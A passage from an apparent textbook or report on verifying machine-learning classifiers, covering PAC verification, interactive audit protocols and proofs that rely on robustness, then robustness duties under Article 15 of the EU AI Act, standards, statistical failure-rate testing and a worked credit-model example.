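A forum that cannot check individual diagnoses may still want to know whether the classifier is as good as it should be. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, proposed PAC verification for this purpose. Let L(h) be the error rate of a classifier h on the distribution D, and let L(H) be the lowest error rate that any classifier in a class H can achieve. The prover, who may be the developer, proposes a classifier. The verifier draws its own labelled examples from D, exchanges messages with the prover, and either outputs a classifier or rejects. PAC verification requires the following:

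- **Completeness:** if the prover is honest, the verifier outputs an h with L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- **Soundness:** whatever the prover does, the verifier either rejects or outputs such an h, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The method is worthwhile only if the verifier needs much less data than it would need to train a classifier itself.

PAC verification tests the classifier against the distribution, regardless of how the developer trained it. A proof that the developer ran the promised training program would not guarantee a good classifier, because the data might have been skewed, or the training might have run correctly and still produced a poor one.

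Checking is easy if the class contains a perfect classifier, so that L(H) is zero, because the verifier only has to estimate the error rate of the proposed classifier. Suppose ε is 10%. With about 15,000 examples, the observed error rate is within one percentage point of the true rate with 90% probability. The verifier accepts if the observed rate is at most 9%. A classifier with a true error rate of 8% or less then has at least a 90% chance of passing, and one with a rate above 10% has at least a 90% chance of failing. The number of examples needed for this check doesn't depend on how complicated the class is, whereas the number needed for learning grows with the class's VC dimension. The same approach works if the best error rate is at most ε/2.

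If no classifier in the class is nearly perfect, the verifier needs both a measured error rate and evidence that no other classifier in the class does much better. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an error rate of 15% could be extremely good or very poor compared with the rest of the class.

Sometimes the prover can supply this evidence in a short *certificate of loss*. Suppose a blood test diagnoses a disease whenever a reading exceeds some cut-off, and the class contains every cut-off. The developer claims that 14% of patients have the disease but a reading below 40, and another 14% are healthy but have a reading above 60. Any cut-off of 40 or more misses everyone in the first group, and any lower cut-off wrongly diagnoses everyone in the second. Every cut-off therefore has an error rate of at least 14%, so one with an error rate of 15% is within one percentage point of the best.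 The verifier only has to check the two percentages on a sample.

A developer would need this kind of evidence to argue that no available classifier could have avoided a given error rate. But the argument covers only the chosen class of classifiers. A better test might combine the blood reading with the patient's age, for example. A developer who chose a poor class could still prove that its classifier was the best in that class, so a forum should ask why the developer chose it.

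Goldwasser and colleagues extend the example to classifiers that divide the range of readings into d sections, each with its own cut-off. The prover sends a certificate for every section. The verifier checks all the claimed percentages together, using a statistical test of whether a sample comes from a stated distribution. This takes far fewer examples than estimating each percentage separately. Verification needs roughly √d examples, while learning needs roughly d. For 10,000 sections, that is roughly 100 examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

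The guarantee here is looser, allowing an error rate of up to 2L(H) + ε. If the best classifier had an error rate of 14%, the verifier could accept one with a rate of 28%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that learning to this looser standard without a prover still takes roughly d examples, so the standard does not account for the saving. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) finds that PAC verification in general is closely related to testing whether data match a stated distribution.

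For other classes, a prover's help saves the verifier almost no examples. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class in which every classifier labels half of the possible inputs 1 and the other half 0. If every true label is 1, a classifier's error rate is the total probability of the inputs it labels 0, so finding the best classifier means finding out which inputs are rare. The verifier needs about as many examples for this as it would to learn without a prover, even if the prover knows the whole distribution.

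*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) extends the approach to goals other than minimising the error rate.

### Dividing the work of an audit

An auditor often wants to check a stated figure, such as an error rate of 6%, without comparing the model with others. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, show how the model's owner can do most of the computation without being trusted. The amount of computation depends on g, the difference between the smallest deviation from the stated figure that the audit should detect and the largest that it should tolerate. The owner evaluates the model on about 1/g² cases and reports the results, and the auditor rechecks about 1/g of them at random. If g is one percentage point, the owner runs tens of thousands of evaluations and the auditor runs a few hundred. If the owner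 falsified 1% of the results, an auditor who rechecked 300 would miss every false one about 5% of the time.

If the cases come from real patients, the auditor still has to collect all of them, and Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can avoid this in general. The protocol reduces only the work of running the model and judging its outputs. A public program that generates synthetic cases would also reduce the work of collecting them, but the result would then apply to the synthetic cases. The owner and auditor may label some cases differently, and the protocol works only if the gap is more than twice their average disagreement. If two dermatologists disagreed on 3% of photographs, for example, the gap would have to exceed six percentage points.

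The same protocol can audit robustness. The auditor generates pairs of an input and a changed version of it, and the protocol estimates how often the model's outputs differ within a pair. Unlike an accuracy audit, this doesn't require trustworthy labels. The guarantee is much weaker than a robustness certificate because, like a test with random noise, it covers only the average over the changes the generator draws, not every permitted change.

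A forum may also hear from two parties who back different models. In *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026), a learner chooses between two models with the help of two competing provers, at least one of whom is honest. The learner sends both provers a random sample of inputs, and they report each model's outputs and the correct answers. If the reports agree, they must be true, because at least one prover is honest. If they differ, the learner checks one disputed value and then relies on the prover who was right about it. The learner needs at most one check, which helps when a check requires an expensive laboratory experiment.

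When both models have very low error rates, a random sample may contain no errors. Canetti and colleagues therefore have the provers help the learner sample only from inputs on which the models disagree. In classification, when all inputs are equally likely, the learner can then choose a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one, while still checking the correct answer only once. The provers may need an enormous amount of computing, and Canetti and colleagues show that this is unavoidable in general. The method also fails if both provers make the same false report, for example because they rely on the same faulty labels.

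### Proofs that depend on robustness

Some verification methods work only if the computation they check is robust. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study long computations that repeatedly consult an outside source, such as a person's judgement. An AI system might need thousands of human judgements to evaluate a long document, too many for a person checking the result to repeat. An earlier proposal, *debate*, has two AI systems argue for opposing answers, but it assumes that they are equally capable and that one is truthful. Chen and colleagues use a single untrusted prover instead.

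They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the outside answers change. In one version of their protocol, the prover makes a cryptographic commitment, like the lender's, to a list of all the questions and answers. It then proves that the computation gives the claimed output with those answers. The verifier picks about 1/ε entries at random and checks each against the outside source. If all are correct, then probably at most a fraction ε of the list is false, and that few errors cannot have changed the output of an ε-robust computation.

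Suppose a computation uses 5,000 judgements and is robust to errors in up to 2% of them. A dishonest prover would have to falsify more than 100 judgements to change the output. A verifier who checked 200 at random would have less than a 2% chance of missing all the false ones.

Without robustness, a single false answer might change the output, and the verifier could be sure of finding it only by checking every answer. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no protocol of this kind can work for all computations. They also give a method that doesn't need robustness, but it works only if the outside source has a special algebraic structure, which human judgement lacks.

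This robustness has the same form as a classifier's, but the changes are to intermediate answers rather than to the input. The output can therefore still vary with the input, so a useful computation can be robust in this sense on every input.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every judgement being right would mean little. They suggest creating it through redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered mistakes, but a dishonest prover can concentrate false judgements on one passage. It therefore does not work for their own motivating example, a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. Suppose nine people judge each of 100 passages. The prover can hide one bad passage by falsifying five of the 900 judgements, or 0.6%. The verifier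 would have to check about 400 judgements to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five, but judging every passage once would take only 100.

The protocol does not test whether a computation is robust, so someone has to show that it is before relying on the protocol. Researchers can sometimes prove this. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) concerns methods for estimating how training data influenced a model. A verifier with limited computing power has an untrusted prover do most of the calculations, then rechecks a random few. The paper proves that the final estimate tolerates a limited number of undetected errors, so these checks are enough. Spot-checking reduces the verifier's work from about 1/ε³ evaluations to about 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error in the result.

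## Robustness as a legal duty: Article 15 of the EU AI Act

In the earlier cases, developers chose whether to make a classifier robust and what to promise about it. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 removes part of that choice by requiring *high-risk* AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because of its purpose, such as selecting job applicants. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness also count, as the leasing federation Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

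### Accidents and attacks

The official text is on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. High-risk systems must be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate level" under paragraph 1, and their performance on all three must stay steady for as long as they are in use. Under paragraph 4, they must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which can be achieved through measures such as backups and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning in use, its developer must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later decisions. For example, a lender's model can create such a loop if it learns only from the loans it approved.

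Paragraph 5 requires the developer to take measures, where appropriate, against outsiders who tamper with training data or pre-trained components, use adversarial examples, or try to extract confidential information.

The Act therefore treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity problem, whereas machine-learning researchers usually discuss them under robustness. The same altered input could come under paragraph 4, on robustness, or paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, because an income given as €31,000 instead of €30,000 may be a typing error or a lie. A certificate covers the change in both cases. A test with random errors is useful evidence under paragraph 4 but weak evidence under paragraph 5, because attackers do not choose their changes at random. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the provisions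 on both subjects.

Article 15(3) requires the instructions for use to declare the system's accuracy and the relevant metrics. Article 13 requires them also to state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity for which the developer tested the system. These instructions go to the organisation that uses the system. For example, a clinic would learn that its skin-cancer classifier is 94% accurate, but neither article requires anyone to tell the patient.

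### Who answers to whom

The duty falls on the *provider*, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or uses it under its own name. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that the duty also applies to providers outside the EU that put systems on the EU market. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is also a provider.

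A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) note in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000.

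The usual forum is a national market surveillance authority, which can investigate a provider and order it to correct or withdraw a system. The European Commission's AI Office generally takes over if one company or group built both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on, or if the system belongs to a very large online platform. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to it. This arrangement has all the elements of accountability in Bovens's sense.

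Most of this scrutiny comes after a system is in use. Before then, the provider must show that the system meets the requirements. Either the provider checks its own system or an independent body does, as Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*. Among systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, independent bodies currently assess only biometric ones, such as face recognition, so a bank would assess its own credit model.

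Authorities also need people who can question a provider's technical evidence. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that governments are struggling to supply the expertise needed to oversee AI agents. Checking an attack report or a solver's proof also takes specialist knowledge.

### Postponed until 2027 and 2028

Article 15 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the same dates. No authority can fine a provider for breaching Article 15 until it applies to the provider's system.

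Systems already on the market when the rules take effect have to comply only once their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank that introduces a credit model in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without meeting Article 15. It may matter a lot whether retraining counts as a significant change of design, since Le and Cao found that retraining a model without changing its design can greatly alter how many inputs a solver certifies.

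The amending regulation also links Article 15 to the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. A system that meets certain conditions in that law counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the provider's declaration of conformity covers those requirements. An authority should check that the declaration covers adversarial examples as well as ordinary software security.

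### Standards and ISO/IEC 24029

The European Parliament and Council gave delays to *harmonised standards* as one reason for the postponement. European standards bodies write these technical documents at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. Providers may show compliance in other ways, but the presumption then doesn't apply.

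Two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, accepted the Commission's request in May 2023, with a deadline of 30 April 2025. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reported that the two bodies expected to finish in early 2026. In July 2026, the legislators still described the standards as delayed.

An international series, ISO/IEC 24029, already covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is a technical report, which the European bodies have adopted. According to Tamponi and colleagues, it divides assessment methods into three groups:

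- **Statistical methods** measure how far performance falls below its level on an unperturbed reference set.
- **Formal methods** prove properties mathematically, but under restrictive assumptions.
- **Empirical methods** rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement.

The attacks on CIFAR-10 networks belong to the statistical group because they compare accuracy with and without perturbations. The solver proofs for aircraft networks are formal. Randomized smoothing combines a theorem with sampling, so it does not fit neatly into either group. Driving a prototype car through fog would be an empirical test.

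Part 2 describes formal methods, but the European bodies had not adopted it by late 2025. A planned third part should cover adversarial robustness and changes in the data distribution.

European adoption of Part 1 does not by itself create a presumption of conformity, although Tamponi and colleagues call it a harmonised standard. They also describe it as too general to guide a provider. It defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no classifier can do. The text is under copyright and not freely available, so a rejected applicant could not easily look up the methods a bank claims to have followed.

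### How specific the law should be

Tamponi and colleagues object that Article 15 sets goals without metrics or thresholds, so providers cannot tell what they have to demonstrate. They argue that a usable requirement has to specify which aspect of performance must stay stable and under which changes. Both depend on the system's purpose, its data and the type of model.

Two studies of medical classifiers tested different kinds of robustness. In one, researchers tested a classifier that detects kidney cancer in tissue images against six kinds of attack at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on X-rays from the United States. A hospital could infer almost nothing about how a classifier would do on one test from its success on the other.

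Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for terms and principles, supplemented by specific standards for each field. A standard for radiology, for instance, would list the changes that matter there and guide the choice of tests and thresholds. A shared collection of recommended methods would keep the guidance up to date, and providers could suggest additions.

This would make it harder for a provider to choose a perturbation set that its classifier happens to withstand. But the suggested additions would only be advisory, and somebody would still have to choose the thresholds, possibly under the influence of providers. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry involvement in standard-setting could weaken the constraints on AI agents, and the same could happen with classifiers.

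There is also a good case for keeping specific thresholds and tests out of the law. The Act covers hiring, lending and medical devices, and no single threshold would suit them all. For example, a limit of 8/255 on changes to each colour value can't be applied to a loan application. Fixed tests also go out of date. A law based on the robustness tests of early 2018 would have allowed several defences that Athalye and colleagues then broke. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* draws on the "reasonably practicable" approach in safety regulation, and proposes criteria for adjusting controls to the severity and uncertainty of each risk.

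Buscemi and colleagues see the Act as a form of regulatory learning, in which experience gradually clarifies what compliance requires. Authorities can learn this way only if providers supply comparable evidence, so Buscemi and colleagues match the Act's requirements to specific checks. For Article 15, these include stress tests, monitoring for changes in the data, deliberately injected faults and a way to hand control to a person. The only check they list for attacks is red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail. They do not mention certificates or solver proofs, which can rule out attacks that red teams miss.

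These positions are compatible, since Tamponi and colleagues want more specific standards and do not ask for a threshold in the Act. Open wording also helps accountability, because a provider has to justify the level it chose and cannot simply point to a number in the law. But a provider may learn only during an investigation that the authority considers its level too low.

### A failure rate set by an authority

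In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure rate in advance. They follow the example of aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours.

In the first stage, the authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of changes under which the output must stay stable. Levy and Perl compare this to setting a speed limit, which also means accepting some accidents. Engineers cannot derive such a limit from the system, so Levy and Perl want the authority to publish it and give reasons.

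In the second stage, the provider tests the system with two existing statistical tools that need no access to the weights. RoMA examines one input at a time:

1. It makes many random changes to the input, all within the permitted range.
2. For each change, it records the network's confidence in the most likely wrong class.
3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, rescaling them if necessary.
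4. It uses the fitted distribution to estimate how often a random change would push the wrong class above a set confidence threshold.

Suppose the scores for one photograph average 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the threshold is 0.5. The threshold is 3.75 standard deviations above the average, so RoMA would estimate a failure rate of about one in 11,000.

A second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for randomly chosen inputs of one class and averages the results. It then adds a margin for sampling error, using the same type of formula as the audit of the lending model. The system passes if the total is at most δ.

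The result assumes that the sampled inputs represent those the system will receive, that the random changes resemble those it will meet in use, and that the scores follow a normal distribution, even far from the average. The last assumption allows RoMA to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in its sample, but the estimate can be too low. If one change in 1,000 produces a confident wrong answer, a sample of 1,000 changes would miss every such case 37% of the time, and the estimate of one in 11,000 would then be too low by a factor of 11. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow region of failures.

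If the scores are not normally distributed, they suggest either checking every possible change, which is rarely practical, or narrowing the permitted range until the scores are. Narrowing the range could exclude the changes that cause problems. They propose that the certificate list the excluded changes, but the authority should also decide whether those exclusions are acceptable.

The aviation limit is far too strict for this test to confirm. Under gRoMA's formula, showing with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion requires at least 2.3 × 10^18 inputs, even if the estimated rate is zero for all of them. At a million inputs per second, that would take 73,000 years. A limit of 1% would require only about 23,000 inputs.

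On small aircraft networks, RoMA's estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1%. This suggests that RoMA may be accurate enough to check a limit of several per cent, but it does not show that RoMA can measure a rate of one in a billion.

gRoMA also examines only inputs that the network classifies correctly before any change. A skin-cancer classifier could therefore pass while still getting 6% of unaltered photographs wrong. Levy and Perl describe the result as a bound on the system's "true failure rate", but it leaves out ordinary errors, so an authority would need a separate limit on those.

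The proposal's example is a car's automatic braking system. The authority divides the permitted risk between glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. The example contains no measurements from a real system. Its limit is also set per hour, while the test estimates failures per changed image. A camera that takes 30 images per second takes 108,000 per hour, so if any single failure could cause an accident, the limit per image would have to be about one in 10^14.

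A worst-case certificate, unlike a limit on the average failure rate, rules out every failure among the permitted changes. Suppose one in ten billion permitted changes to a photograph makes a pedestrian disappear from the network's output. The average failure rate is within a limit of one in a billion, but an attacker might still find such a change, and no valid worst-case certificate could cover the photograph for that range of changes. Levy and Perl exclude attacks from their method, so its results could support compliance with paragraph 4 of Article 15 but not with paragraph 5.

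They turn to statistics partly because they consider solver proofs impractical for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. That is no longer always true. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved robustness properties of a network with 138 million parameters. Where a proof is feasible, an authority does not have to rely on an average.

The first stage would be useful whichever test followed it, because it would make a specific authority accountable for the accepted level of risk. Article 15 does not assign this stage to anyone. Paragraph 2 only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

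### What a robustness audit should contain

A completed test does not show compliance unless somebody judges the result. *Article 15*, a guide to the provision by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes-or-no question about whether robustness test reports exist. A provider could truthfully answer "yes" even if its system had failed every test.

Owotogbe and colleagues define an audit as a judgement on whether the evidence supports a stated claim. They drew 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 earlier studies, asked 128 practitioners to rate them, and added one more in response to comments.

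An audit should begin with a testable claim, such as "accuracy stays above 90% under this type and strength of noise", rather than a vague one like "the classifier is robust". It should state the system's boundaries, which disturbances and failures the audit covers, and why it leaves others out. The test data should cover the relevant groups of people and conditions of use, and the auditor should know where the data came from. If one kind of test is not enough, the auditor should add others.

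Owotogbe and colleagues also want an independent reviewer with enough access to support the conclusion, and a role for people whom failures would harm. The report should state the remaining risks, the effects on accuracy and fairness, and the limits of the evidence. The organisation should assign responsibility for correcting problems, monitor the system in use, and repeat the assessment when the model, data or known attacks change. The requirement added after the survey concerns outside components, such as a model bought from another company, which the auditor may not be able to inspect.

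Practitioners agreed with the requirements in 81% of their ratings, but only 143 of the 1,720 people invited responded. The survey measured whether the requirements seemed relevant and practical, and Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the requirements work in real audits. The list leaves the acceptance threshold to each audit, so it does not specify what level of robustness is "appropriate".

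### A credit classifier under Article 15

Suppose a bank trains a small neural network on 20 facts about each applicant to predict who will repay a loan, and first uses it in 2028. The bank is the provider, and Article 15 applies. Different evidence would help to show that the network meets each part of the article.

| Requirement | Relevant evidence | Also needed |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate, consistent accuracy (paragraph 1) | Test-set accuracy, measured repeatedly | A reason for the chosen level |
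| Declared accuracy (paragraph 3) | Test-set accuracy | Suitable metrics |
| Resilience to errors (paragraph 4) | Tests with realistic errors, certificates, solver proofs | A fallback when data are missing or doubtful |
| Feedback loops (paragraph 4) | Accuracy on new applicants over time | Repayment data beyond the model's own approvals |
| Adversarial examples (paragraph 5) | Attack results, certificates, solver proofs | Checks on applicants' documents |
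| Tampering with training data (paragraph 5) | None of these is sufficient | Records of data sources and access |

Suppose the network predicts repayment correctly for 92% of past loans. As with the skin-cancer classifier, that figure does not show which errors the network makes, so the bank should also declare what share of defaults the network detects and how many reliable borrowers it would refuse. The bank made those loans only to applicants it had approved, so the results may not hold for all applicants.

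For paragraph 5, the bank has to consider what an applicant could fake, such as a bank balance raised for a few days with borrowed money. An attack would search for false values, within stated limits, that turn a refusal into an approval. A certificate for an approved application could show that no deception within those limits changed the outcome. If an application cannot be certified, an employee could check the documents. A court might still have to decide whether a dishonest applicant is an "unauthorised third party" under paragraph 5.

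Solvers can also check requirements other than local robustness. The bank might specify that a higher income, with everything else unchanged, must never turn an approval into a refusal. A solver could try to prove this for every possible applicant by comparing two copies of the network.

For paragraph 4, the bank might promise that an error of up to €1,000 in recorded income would change no more than 1% of decisions. In whole euros, that gives 2,001 possible incomes per applicant. The bank could test all of them for 10,000 applicants with about 20 million runs of the network, which is feasible if the network is small. If recorded debt could be wrong by the same amount, there would be about four million combinations per applicant, and a solver that checks whole regions of inputs at once would be more practical.

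The supervisor could repeat the income test on 10,000 new applicants. If the decision could change for 150 of them when the bank had promised at most 100, the excess would be five standard errors, too large to blame on chance. The bank would have to explain why it had broken its promise. If it had never stated a limit, the supervisor would first have to argue that 1.5% was not an "appropriate level" of robustness.
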